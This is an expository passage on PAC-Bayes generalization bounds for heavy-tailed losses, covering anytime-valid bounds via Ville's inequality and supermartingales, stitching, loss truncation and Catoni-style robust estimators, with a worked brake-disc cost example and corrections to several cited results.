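A small λ now reduces the last term only as λ^ε, so the best λ shrinks as n^(−1/(1+ε)), faster than 1/√n. With that λ, the two added terms become

$$M_p^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

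For ε = 1 this is the second-moment bound. The dependence on δ remains logarithmic even when the variance is infinite, but small values of ε require very large samples.

| ε | Rate | Increase in sample size needed to halve the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

When several moments are known, a lower one can give a smaller added term than the highest. For the cost distribution above, M_p grows without limit as p approaches 1.6. With 1,000 examples and the brake tests' KL divergence, the added term is lowest near p = 1.4, at 12.8 euros. With a million examples, the faster rate at higher p matters more, and p = 1.5 gives 1.4 euros.

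*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) reaches the same rate using a moment centred at the mean, but for the gap averaged over all samples, so it gives no confidence level for a single sample. It also notes that a finite first moment alone does not guarantee any power of n as a rate. Likewise, the exponent in the formula above goes to zero as ε does.

### The same asymmetry beyond averages

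In October 2026 Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended the one-sided argument from averages to general functions of independent variables. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool for such functions, requires that changing one input can change the function f by at most a fixed amount. Their version requires instead that f have an upper limit in each input. Let D_k be the gap between f and the highest value it could reach if only input k changed, and let V_p be an upper limit on the sum of E[D_k^p], with the other inputs held fixed at any values. For p between 1 and 2 and every t > 0,

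$$\mathbb{P}\big(f-\mathbb{E}f\ge t\big)\;\le\;\exp\left(-\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{t^{p/(p-1)}}{V_p^{1/(p-1)}}\right)$$

If f is minus the empirical risk, the largest possible gap is ℓ(h, z_k)/n, the amount f rises when the loss on z_k is replaced with zero. V_p then equals M_p/n^(p−1), and the result is Aminian's inequality for a single hypothesis, with the same constants. The proof applies the same inequality for e^(−x) to one input at a time. Its new step bounds the CGF of f by the largest possible sum of the one-input CGFs, even when f is not a sum.

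The probability of a large deviation in the other direction falls only as a power of its size because, as Eshima and colleagues point out, a single extreme observation can dominate an average of heavy-tailed variables. Earlier McDiarmid-type inequalities that allow infinite variance do not assume a one-sided bound, and their tail bounds also fall only polynomially.

The general inequality also gives a risk bound without a prior or posterior. Take f to be the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over a class of hypotheses. The hypothesis that would attain the maximum if example k had zero loss depends only on the other examples. The gap D_k is therefore at most that one hypothesis's loss on example k, divided by n. This is why a limit on each hypothesis's moment is enough, and the proof doesn't need the moment of the largest loss in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in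 the class satisfies

$$L(h)\;\le\;\hat L(h)+2\mathfrak{R}_n+M_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$$

The Rademacher complexity ℜ_n measures how closely the losses in the class can match randomly assigned signs. It plays the role that the KL divergence plays in a PAC-Bayes bound, but it depends on the whole class rather than on the chosen posterior. A bound on M_p does not ensure that ℜ_n shrinks with the sample size, or even that it is finite.

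## Supermartingale bounds that hold at every sample size

The second-moment bound, as stated so far, holds at one sample size, which the user must choose before seeing the data. In practice, people often check results as they come in. The brake manufacturer might test discs until the bound drops below the 40 euros that a manual inspection costs. The bound can fail on different samples at different sample sizes, so checking it repeatedly raises the chance of seeing it fail at least once. If the added term shrinks as 1/√n, somebody who kept checking forever would almost surely see the bound fail, because the largest deviations of an average shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

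An anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once with probability 1 − δ, so the user can stop collecting data whenever the result looks good. We get one by changing only the Markov step of the proof.

### From Markov's inequality to Ville's

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is an example. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present one, as in a game that favours the house.

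Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro, bets on fair coin tosses and never goes into debt. By Markov's inequality, the probability of holding at least 20 euros after the thousandth toss is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the probability of holding 20 euros at any time during the game. In general, if X₀, X₁, X₂, … is a non-negative supermartingale with X₀ = 1, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left(X_n\ge\frac1\delta\ \text{for some }n\right)\;\le\;\delta$$

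To prove this, suppose the gambler stops playing when their wealth first reaches 1/δ. Stopping does not turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth is still at most 1 after every toss. A gambler who has reached 1/δ by toss n still has at least that much, so by Markov's inequality the probability of having reached it is at most δ. This holds for every n, and therefore also for the whole game.

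Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, write that essentially all anytime-valid methods depend on Ville's inequality. Their version lets the threshold rise over time and the lower bound of zero fall.

The second-moment bound shows how Ville's inequality enters a PAC-Bayes proof. For a fixed hypothesis h and a fixed λ, let

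$$W_n(h)=\exp\left(\lambda n\big(L(h)-\hat L(h)\big)-\frac{n\lambda^2M(h)}{2}\right)$$

The inequality for e^(−x) implies that each new example multiplies W_n(h) by a factor whose expectation is at most 1. W_n(h) is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1. So is its average over the prior, because the prior does not depend on the data. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average stays below 1/δ at every sample size. The change of measure holds for every sample and every posterior, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

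If λ stays fixed, the fixed-sample bound of Rivasplata and colleagues thus holds at all sample sizes without any extra term, as do the fixed-λ bounds for bounded and sub-Gaussian losses. But the user cannot set λ = 1/√n and update it as the sample grows. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality requires a single supermartingale over time, so a collection of variables that each satisfy Markov's inequality at their own sample size is not enough.

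### The Bercu–Touati process

*PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) uses Ville's inequality to prove a bound for martingales with unbounded steps. The bound doesn't require independent examples or non-negative variables.

For each hypothesis h, let D₁(h), D₂(h), … be random steps with expected value zero given the past, and let S_n(h) be their sum. Write E_{i−1} for the expectation given the first i − 1 examples. The proof uses two measures of variation, one observed and one expected:

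$$[S]_n(h)=\sum_{i=1}^nD_i(h)^2,\qquad\langle S\rangle_n(h)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{i-1}\big[D_i(h)^2\big]$$

Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati showed in 2008 that, for every real number η, the process

$$B_n(h)=\exp\left(\eta S_n(h)-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\big([S]_n(h)+\langle S\rangle_n(h)\big)\right)$$

is a supermartingale. The theorem follows in five steps:

1. For every real x, e^(x − x²/2) is at most 1 + x + x²/2. The logarithm of the right-hand side minus that of the left is zero at x = 0, falls before that point and rises after it.
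2. Set x = ηD_i(h) and take the expectation given the past. The middle term vanishes, which leaves at most 1 + η²E_{i−1}[D_i(h)²]/2. This is at most exp(η²E_{i−1}[D_i(h)²]/2).
3. Each step therefore multiplies B_n(h) by a factor with a conditional expectation of at most 1.
4. The average of B_n(h) over the prior is also a supermartingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality keeps it below 1/δ at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.
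5. The change of measure turns this into a bound for every posterior. Using η = λ and η = −λ, each with failure probability δ/2, limits deviations in both directions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample size n and every posterior Q then satisfy

$$|S_n(Q)|\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda2\big([S]_n(Q)+\langle S\rangle_n(Q)\big)$$

where S_n(Q), [S]_n(Q) and ⟨S⟩_n(Q) are posterior averages. In 2012 Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues had proved a similar inequality that contained only the expected squares, but they needed a known limit C on the size of each step and a λ of at most 1/C. Subtracting the observed squares as well makes both conditions unnecessary, because a very large step then reduces B_n(h) instead of inflating it.

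For independent examples and D_i(h) = L(h) − ℓ(h, z_i), the sum [S]_n + ⟨S⟩_n equals n² times the semi-empirical quantity V(h) of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, so the two methods control the same exponential moment. Haddouche and Guedj extend the result to dependent data and to all sample sizes.

### The corollary for independent data

For a non-negative loss, (ℓ(h, z_i) − L(h))² plus the variance is at most ℓ(h, z_i)² + M(h). The theorem then gives, for all n and Q at once,

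$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac\lambda2\hat M(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac\lambda2M(Q)$$

The terms on the right are:

- the empirical risk L̂(Q);
- a penalty for the average squared loss on the sample, M̂(Q);
- the usual term for the distance from prior to posterior and for the required confidence;
- a penalty for the expected squared loss on a new example, M(Q).

The user can compute all of these from the sample except M(Q), for which they have to supply an upper limit.

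The 2 inside the logarithm is unnecessary because an upper bound on risk needs only one direction. The process W_n(h) also gives the same inequality without the penalty for M̂(Q). For 1,000 discs with a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros, the corollary's added terms total 13.4 euros with the ideal λ, compared with 8.7 euros for the one-sided bound. The corollary is mainly of interest as a special case of a theorem that covers dependent data and both directions.

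*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) obtains a tighter version from a related process. Its penalties are λM̂(Q)/6 and λM(Q)/3, which add up to λM(Q)/2 when the sample is typical. When the sample contains no accident but accidents contribute 10⁹ square euros to M, the added terms fall from about 2,700 to 2,200 euros. Almost all of the 2,200 euros comes from the number that the user supplied.

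Haddouche and Guedj suggest training a predictor by minimising the computable part of their bound. This objective replaces ℓ with ℓ + λℓ²/2, so it penalises hypotheses with occasional large losses more than the usual objective does, but only if those losses appear in the sample.

They also state, incorrectly, that for squared error it is enough for the data to have a finite variance if the posteriors have bounded means and variances. For this loss, M(h) is the expected fourth power of the error, so the data must have a finite fourth moment.

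### From an exponential average to a second moment

Under the HYPE condition, where each hypothesis has its own maximum loss K(h), M(h) is at most K(h)². With nλ = n^α, as in the HYPE theorem, Haddouche and Guedj's corollary becomes

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\hat M(Q)}{2n^{1-\alpha}}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n^\alpha}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[K(h)^2]}{2n^{1-\alpha}}$$

The new bound replaces the earlier theorem's logarithm of a prior average of exp(K(h)²/(2n^{1−2α})) with the second moment of K under the posterior. In linear regression, K grows in proportion to the norm of the weight vector, so this second moment is finite for every Gaussian posterior and the prior can have any variance. The second moment is also finite for a deep network whose maximum loss grows as the product of its layers' weights, a case that the HYPE theorem could not cover under any Gaussian prior.

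The posterior average also removes the influence of brake test D, which has a maximum cost of 10,000 euros and no posterior weight. With equal prior weights on the four tests, the HYPE theorem gave an added term of 357 euros. The new bound lowers it to 87 euros if the root-mean-square cost on the sample is 100 euros. But if K(h) is known, applying Hoeffding's lemma to each hypothesis and subtracting nλ²K(h)²/8 in the exponent also produces a supermartingale, and lowers the added term to 43 euros.

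Haddouche and Guedj write that their version of the HYPE bound holds at every sample size. This is true only if λ is fixed as n changes, but in the formula above λ depends on n.

### What a fixed λ costs

If λ is constant, the KL divergence term vanishes as the sample grows, but the penalties for squared losses remain. For a fixed posterior, the added terms approach λM(Q) in Haddouche and Guedj's corollary and λM(Q)/2 in the one-sided bound. The bound therefore holds at every sample size but does not converge to the true risk. Haddouche and Guedj still recommend a fixed λ for a learner that needs guarantees at all times, and compare it to the fixed step size in stochastic gradient descent.

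There are several ways to make an anytime-valid bound converge. Chugg and colleagues allow a different λ_i for each example, provided that it depends only on earlier examples. The earlier factors of the supermartingale then stay as they are when a new one arrives. For independent data and a common limit M, the result is

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\ell(h,z_i)]}{\sum_i\lambda_i}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac M2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

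If λ_i falls roughly as 1/√(i ln i), the last term shrinks almost as fast as √(ln n/n), but the first term is now a weighted average in which early examples count more. With weights of 1/√i and 10,000 discs, a 10-million-euro accident on the first disc raises this average by about 50,000 euros, compared with 1,000 euros in an ordinary average. The bound still holds, but its value depends heavily on the order of the discs.

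Stitching keeps the ordinary average. As *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes it, the user divides time into epochs that grow geometrically, fixes a suitable λ for each, and divides δ among the epochs. The epochs can run from 1 disc to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on. A million discs then need only about 20 epochs, so the union bound loosens the bound only slightly. The added term shrinks as √(ln ln n/n), the best possible rate according to the law of the iterated logarithm.

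Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that any fixed-sample bound can become anytime-valid without a supermartingale. It is enough to apply the bound at each sample size n with failure probability 6δ/(π²n²), since these probabilities add up to δ over all n. This adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to the KL divergence in the bound, an increase of 14.3 when n = 1,000. They conclude that supermartingales save only a logarithmic factor in high-probability bounds, and that their main advantage is in handling dependent data.

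The last method averages the supermartingale over λ as well as over the prior. Chugg and colleagues do this for sub-Gaussian losses, using a Gaussian distribution for λ with a variance β that the user fixes in advance. For a non-negative loss, we can average over positive values of λ only, with M in place of σ². Writing s_n for 1 + βnM, we get

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{2s_n}{\beta n^2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\frac12\ln s_n+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}$$

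for all n and Q at once. The formula in the December 2023 version of their paper is smaller, because it counts KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) once where the integral gives it twice. This slip accounts for their claim to improve McAllester's bound by a factor of √2.

The table shows the added terms in euros for M = 10,000 square euros, δ = 0.05 and the brake tests' KL divergence. The λ in the second column suits 1,000 discs, and β is one millionth per square euro. The first bound holds only at one sample size chosen in advance, while the others hold at all sample sizes.

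| Discs | One sample size | Constant λ | Union bound over n | Stitching | Gaussian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.5 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.87 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 4.3 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The constant λ works best near the sample size the user chose it for. The Gaussian average does well over the whole range and, unlike the other methods in the table, doesn't require a guess at the KL divergence. Its advantage over stitching would eventually disappear, because its ln n term grows faster than stitching's ln ln n term.

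### A general recipe and dependent data

Chugg and colleagues developed their recipe at the same time as Haddouche and Guedj were working on theirs, and it includes Haddouche and Guedj's theorems as special cases. The user finds, for each hypothesis, a process U_n(h) such that exp(U_n(h)) is a supermartingale with an initial expectation of at most 1. Averaging over the prior, changing the measure and applying Ville's inequality then give, for all n and Q,

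$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[U_n(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta$$

Some familiar bounds do not fit this scheme. The Seeger–Langford bound, for example, limits the binary KL divergence between the empirical risk and the risk, which is not a sum over examples. For such bounds, Chugg and colleagues use processes that run backwards in time. This approach requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and it gives slightly looser bounds.

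In the forward version the examples can depend on each other. Let L_i(h) and M_i(h) be the expected loss and expected squared loss on example i, given the earlier examples. With a constant λ, the second-moment bound becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_i(h)]\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[M_i(h)]$$

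The left-hand side is now the average conditional risk over the recorded examples. Suppose a tool in the brake factory wears down, making each disc slightly more likely to crack than the one before. The theorem still bounds the average expected cost for the discs already tested, but not the cost for next month's discs, because the tool will be more worn by then.

The user also needs an upper limit on every M_i(h). Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the conditions on the data requires stronger conditions on the loss. *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025) makes a similar point about conditional variances, which are rarely observable. For example, a manufacturer may know the variance of costs under normal production but not how it changes as a tool wears.

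A different supermartingale can somewhat reduce what the user has to know. *Intrinsic dimension concentration inequalities for self-adjoint operators* (2026) lists a variant of the Bercu–Touati process that subtracts the observed squares of the upward steps and the expected squares of the downward ones. For S_n = n(L − L̂), a step is downward when a loss exceeds its mean, so the user needs to bound only the expected squared excess over the mean. Rare, very large losses contribute almost all of their squared deviation to this expectation, so the variant does not help with them.

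### Learning one example at a time

An online learner updates its predictor after every example. Haddouche and Guedj allow a new prior P_i and a new posterior Q_i at each step, where P_i can depend on all earlier examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all sequences of posteriors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_i}[L_i(h)]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_i}[\ell(h,z_i)]+\frac{\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P_i)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda2\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_i}\big[(\ell(h,z_i)-L_i(h))^2+v_i(h)\big]$$

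where v_i(h) is the variance of the loss on example i, given the past. Their earlier online bound, also from 2022, required a bounded loss and held for only one sample size and one sequence of posteriors.

The bound includes a KL term for every step, and these can add up quickly. But if the learner predicts each example with a distribution chosen beforehand, we can set Q_i = P_i, and all the KL terms vanish. This makes the bound considerably smaller for a large neural network, whose KL divergence may run into the thousands. The guarantee then covers the average performance during learning, not the final predictor.

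Each P_i applies only to example i, which arrives after the learner has chosen P_i. This restriction is essential. A theorem by Chugg and colleagues is wrong as stated because it lets the user change the prior midway and keep the earlier examples in the bound, adding only a small logarithmic term. A manufacturer could try a million tests, pick the one with the luckiest record, and make it both the new prior and the posterior. The KL divergence would then be zero, so the bound would include no penalty for the selection.

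### Bandits and the cost of controlling the observed squares

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of m actions and sees only the reward of the chosen action. To estimate each action's reward in a given round, the player divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action and assigns zero to the other actions. These estimates are correct on average but can be very large when the probability is small.

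Haddouche and Guedj assume that no action's expected squared reward exceeds C and that the player chooses every action with probability at least ε_n in each of the first n rounds. Let Δ(Q) be the regret, the expected loss of reward from following Q instead of always taking the best action, and Δ̂_n(Q) its estimate. For one fixed n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\Delta(Q)-\hat\Delta_n(Q)|\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{C\left(1+\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)\left(\ln m+\ln\frac4\delta\right)}{n\varepsilon_n}}$$

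for every Q. (Their statement leaves out C, but their proof contains it.) For bounded rewards, Seldin and colleagues had a constant of e − 2, about 0.72, in place of 1 + 2m/δ. With ten actions and δ = 0.05, the new factor is 401.

The 1/δ comes from the observed squares [S]_n, which the player cannot compute because they depend on the unknown expected rewards. Haddouche and Guedj bound these squares by applying Markov's inequality directly to them, separately for each action, which introduces a factor of 1/δ. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% therefore multiplies the bound by 13, whereas the logarithmic terms alone would multiply it by 1.3.

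The result also no longer holds for all n simultaneously. A union bound over n would replace δ with a multiple of δ/n², which puts n² in the numerator under the square root and only n in the denominator, so the bound would grow with the number of rounds. Haddouche and Guedj call their treatment naive and leave a better one as an open question.

If rewards are non-negative, the one-sided process W_n avoids the observed squares and gives an upper bound on each action's expected reward that depends only logarithmically on δ. But regret is the difference between two expected rewards, so bounding it also requires a lower bound on the expected reward of the action under consideration. One extremely large reward can make a poor action look excellent, and the one-sided bound does not protect against that error.

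### Moments of order between 1 and 2

In their discussion of heavy tails, Chugg and colleagues left open whether there is an anytime-valid PAC-Bayes bound that assumes only a bounded moment of some order p between 1 and 2. Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas had already constructed supermartingales under this assumption, but these did not lead to an explicit formula for the risk.

For non-negative losses and upper bounds on risk, the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p from the discussion of infinite variance provides an answer. If E[ℓ(h, z)^p] is at most M_p for every hypothesis, then

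$$\exp\left(\lambda n\big(L(h)-\hat L(h)\big)-\frac{n\lambda^pM_p}{p}\right)$$

is a supermartingale that starts at 1. The fixed-sample bound for infinite variance therefore holds for all n and Q at once, provided that λ stays the same. In the earlier example with p = 1.4, the added terms were 12.8 euros for 1,000 examples. If the sample grows and λ does not change, the term λ^(p−1)M_p/p stays at 9.1 euros. Stitching would again make the bound converge.

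The one-sided argument does not extend to two-sided bounds. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues, 2024) proves two-sided bounds that hold at all sample sizes for p between 1 and 2, including for dependent data with a constant conditional mean, and that depend logarithmically on δ. But they are for estimating a single mean, without a prior or posterior, and they replace the ordinary average with one that truncates extreme observations. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) uses truncation in a PAC-Bayes bound for a fixed sample size. Its formulas apply for every p above 1, and a union bound over n makes them anytime-valid.

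A two-sided bound with a logarithmic dependence on δ needs some such change to the estimate. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the ordinary average has an exponentially worse dependence on δ when the tails are heavy.

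## Capping the loss or changing the estimate

The bounds so far use the plain average of the sample losses. Other methods limit large losses before averaging them. A cap gives the loss the known range that Hoeffding's lemma needs, and the user then makes a separate assumption about losses above the cap. Robust statistics offers a smoother version, in which extreme observations still count but have limited influence. For language models, researchers change the model itself so that its loss has a maximum.

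### Splitting the loss at a cap

Alquier studied truncation for PAC-Bayes bounds in his 2006 doctoral thesis. The user fixes a cap a before seeing the data and splits each non-negative loss into two parts:

$$\ell=\min(\ell,a)+\max(\ell-a,0)$$

The capped loss lies between 0 and a, so any theorem for bounded losses applies to it. The rest is the excess above the cap, and the user has to supply an upper limit E_a on its expected value. Write L̂_a(Q) for the average capped loss on the sample. McAllester's bound then gives

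$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L_a(Q)+a\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}+E_a$$

The softened losses of Haddouche and colleagues follow the same plan, with the maximum loss K(h) limiting the excess.

A higher cap increases the second term and reduces the third. Suppose that E[ℓ^p] is at most M_p for every hypothesis, for some p above 1. The ratio of max(x − a, 0) to x^p is largest at x = pa/(p − 1), and therefore

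$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-a,0)\big]\;\le\;\frac{(p-1)^{p-1}}{p^p}\cdot\frac{M_p}{a^{p-1}}$$

For p = 2 the right-hand side is M/(4a). If the brake manufacturer can justify assuming a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros, the added terms for 1,000 discs are 0.063a + 2,500/a. Their sum is smallest at a cap of about 200 euros, where each term is about 12.5 euros and the total is 25. The factor 0.063 shrinks with more data, so the best cap rises. Ignoring logarithms, it grows as n^(1/(2p)) and the sum of the added terms shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/(2p)), which for p = 2 is only n^(−1/4). The second-moment bound needs the same assumption, but its added term is 8.7 euros instead of 25 and shrinks as 1/√n.

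Alquier's own theorem treats the capped part more carefully. It sets a = 1/λ and replaces the average capped loss with

$$\tilde L(h)=-\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\big(1-\lambda\min(\ell(h,z_i),a)\big)$$

The product of the n factors 1 − λmin(ℓ, a) has an expectation of exactly (1 − λL_a(h))^n, where L_a(h) is the capped risk, so the proof doesn't need Hoeffding's lemma. The result is

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\left[1-\exp\left(-\lambda\tilde L(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)\right]+E_a$$

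(His introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds states the result with the ordinary empirical risk in place of L̃, which makes it false in general.) The bound with L̃ is fragile because if a single loss in the sample reaches the cap, under any hypothesis to which Q gives positive weight, then L̃(Q) is infinite and the right-hand side is just a + E_a.

### Faster rates when the sample shows little loss

Alquier set the cap at √n. He later wrote that the excess term dominates when the tails are heavy and slows down convergence. The 2024 note by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues shows that a different cap can prevent this. It combines truncation with a sharper theorem for bounded losses from an earlier paper by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. In its simplest form, for all posteriors and all γ > 1 at once,

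$$L_a(Q)\;\le\;\gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\;\hat L_a(Q)+\gamma a\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}$$

The cap is now divided by n instead of √n. With a = (M_p n)^(1/p), both this term and the excess shrink as n^(−(p−1)/p). The rate is 1/√n for p = 2. As p grows, the rate approaches 1/n and the cap approaches the largest possible loss. A second theorem in the note adapts the cap to the KL divergence by dividing the possible outcomes into slices, as in the sub-Gaussian case.

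The note sets losses above a to zero instead of capping them, and its constant for this step is too small when p is greater than 2. It bounds the expected discarded loss by M_p/((p − 1)a^(p−1)), which only bounds the expected excess above a. Setting a loss to zero also removes the part below a, so the correct bound is M_p/a^(p−1). The rate stays the same. Capping removes only the excess, so the note's constant would be valid for it.

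A more serious drawback is that the factor in front of the empirical risk is always greater than 1. At γ = 1.58, the value in the note's plots, this factor is also 1.58. If the average cost in the manufacturer's sample is 10 euros, the bound is 15.8 euros plus 11.2 euros for the other terms, or 27 euros. The second-moment bound gives 18.7 euros. A larger γ brings the factor closer to 1 but increases the term that contains the cap. The table shows how fast the bound approaches the true risk with the best γ and cap, again ignoring logarithms.

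| Highest known moment p | No loss in the sample | Positive risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| 4 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/7) |
| 10 | n^(−9/10) | n^(−9/19) |

When the risk is positive, truncation therefore converges more slowly than the second-moment bound for every p. It can still give a much tighter bound if the sample has almost no loss and the user knows a high moment. Suppose a million brake discs produced no costly error and the fourth root of the fourth moment is at most 200 euros. The added terms are then about 4 cents, compared with 27 cents for the second-moment bound with a root-mean-square cost of 100 euros.

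The note also has a result for losses whose variance is at most σ². The second moment is the variance plus the squared risk, so the authors insert this sum into their theorem for p = 2 and solve for the risk. Let

$$y=\frac{\gamma}{n}\left(1.1\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{20e\pi^2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right)$$

If y is less than 1/4, the bound is

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,\hat L(Q)+2\sigma\sqrt y}{1-2\sqrt y}$$

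The bound depends logarithmically on δ, whereas earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with bounded variance depended on a power of 1/δ. The cap used in the proof depends on the unknown risk, so strictly speaking the proof needs a further union bound over caps. For the brake manufacturer, with σ = 100 euros and γ = 1.58, the right-hand side is 2.24 times the empirical risk plus 41.5 euros.

In the earlier example, where all costs lie between 990 and 1,010 euros, the factor of 2.24 pushes the bound above 2,200 euros for 1,000 discs. A variance condition should be most useful in cases like this, where the costs are large but similar. Subtracting the known minimum from every loss works much better.

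### Catoni's influence function

Olivier Catoni proposed a way to estimate the mean of a heavy-tailed variable that limits the influence of each observation. It uses a bounded, non-decreasing function g that satisfies

$$-\ln\left(1-u+\frac{u^2}{2}\right)\;\le\;g(u)\;\le\;\ln\left(1+u+\frac{u^2}{2}\right)$$

Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, uses a version due to Catoni and Ilaria Giulini. It equals u − u³/6 when u lies between −√2 and √2, and stays constant at ±2√2/3, or about ±0.94, outside that interval. For a scale s > 0, the robust estimate of the risk is

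$$\hat L_g(h)=\frac sn\sum_{i=1}^ng\left(\frac{\ell(h,z_i)}{s}\right)$$

Losses far below s count almost in full, while any loss above √2 s counts as 0.94s. As s grows, the estimate approaches the ordinary average.

The two inequalities for g make the exponential moment finite in both directions. Since e^(g(u)) is at most 1 + u + u²/2, the expectation of e^(g(ℓ/s)) is at most exp(L(h)/s + M/(2s²)), however heavy the upper tail of the loss. The same argument works for e^(−g). For one fixed hypothesis, Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

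$$|\hat L_g(h)-L(h)|\;\le\;\frac{M}{2s}+\frac{s\ln\frac1\delta}{n}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(nM/(2 ln(1/δ))), where it equals √(2M ln(1/δ)/n). The ordinary average satisfies a bound of this form in only one direction. With the brake manufacturer's usual numbers, s is about 1,290 euros, and the estimate is within 7.7 euros of the true risk with probability 90%.

An upper bound on risk can hold even when the average training loss is far above the true risk, but a single extreme loss can then make the bound too large to be useful. A learner that compares hypotheses by their average losses may also reject a good one because of a single example with an extreme loss.

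Like the second-moment bound, the robust estimate is less accurate when all losses share a large common part. Holland therefore suggests using part of the sample for a rough estimate, subtracting that estimate from the remaining losses and estimating the mean of the differences. For costs between 990 and 1,010 euros and 1,000 discs split evenly, this reduces the margin of error from about 77 euros to 12. The probability of failure increases from 2δ to at most 4δ.

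### Holland's PAC-Bayes bound

Holland's theorem puts the robust estimate in place of the empirical risk. It assumes:

- independent examples, a non-negative loss and a prior fixed without the data;
- a second moment of at most M and a third moment of at most M₃ for every hypothesis;
- a risk of at most √(nM/(4 ln(1/δ))) for every hypothesis;
- a failure probability δ of at most e^(−1/9), or about 0.89;
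- the scale s = √(nM/(2 ln(1/δ))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L_g(Q)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\frac12\ln\frac{8\pi M}{\delta^2}+M-1+\nu_n\right]+O\left(\frac1n\right)$$

The third moment enters only the O(1/n) term. The cap on the risk holds automatically once n is at least 4 ln(1/δ), which is 12 examples for δ = 0.05, because a second moment of at most M implies a risk of at most √M. With that many examples, we don't need to know the risk in order to bound it. The bracket adds M, which has units of squared loss, to pure numbers, so the bound depends on the unit of currency.

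The last term in the bracket depends on the prior:

$$\nu_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\sqrt n(L(h)-\hat L_g(h))}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{L(h)-\hat L_g(h)}\big]}$$

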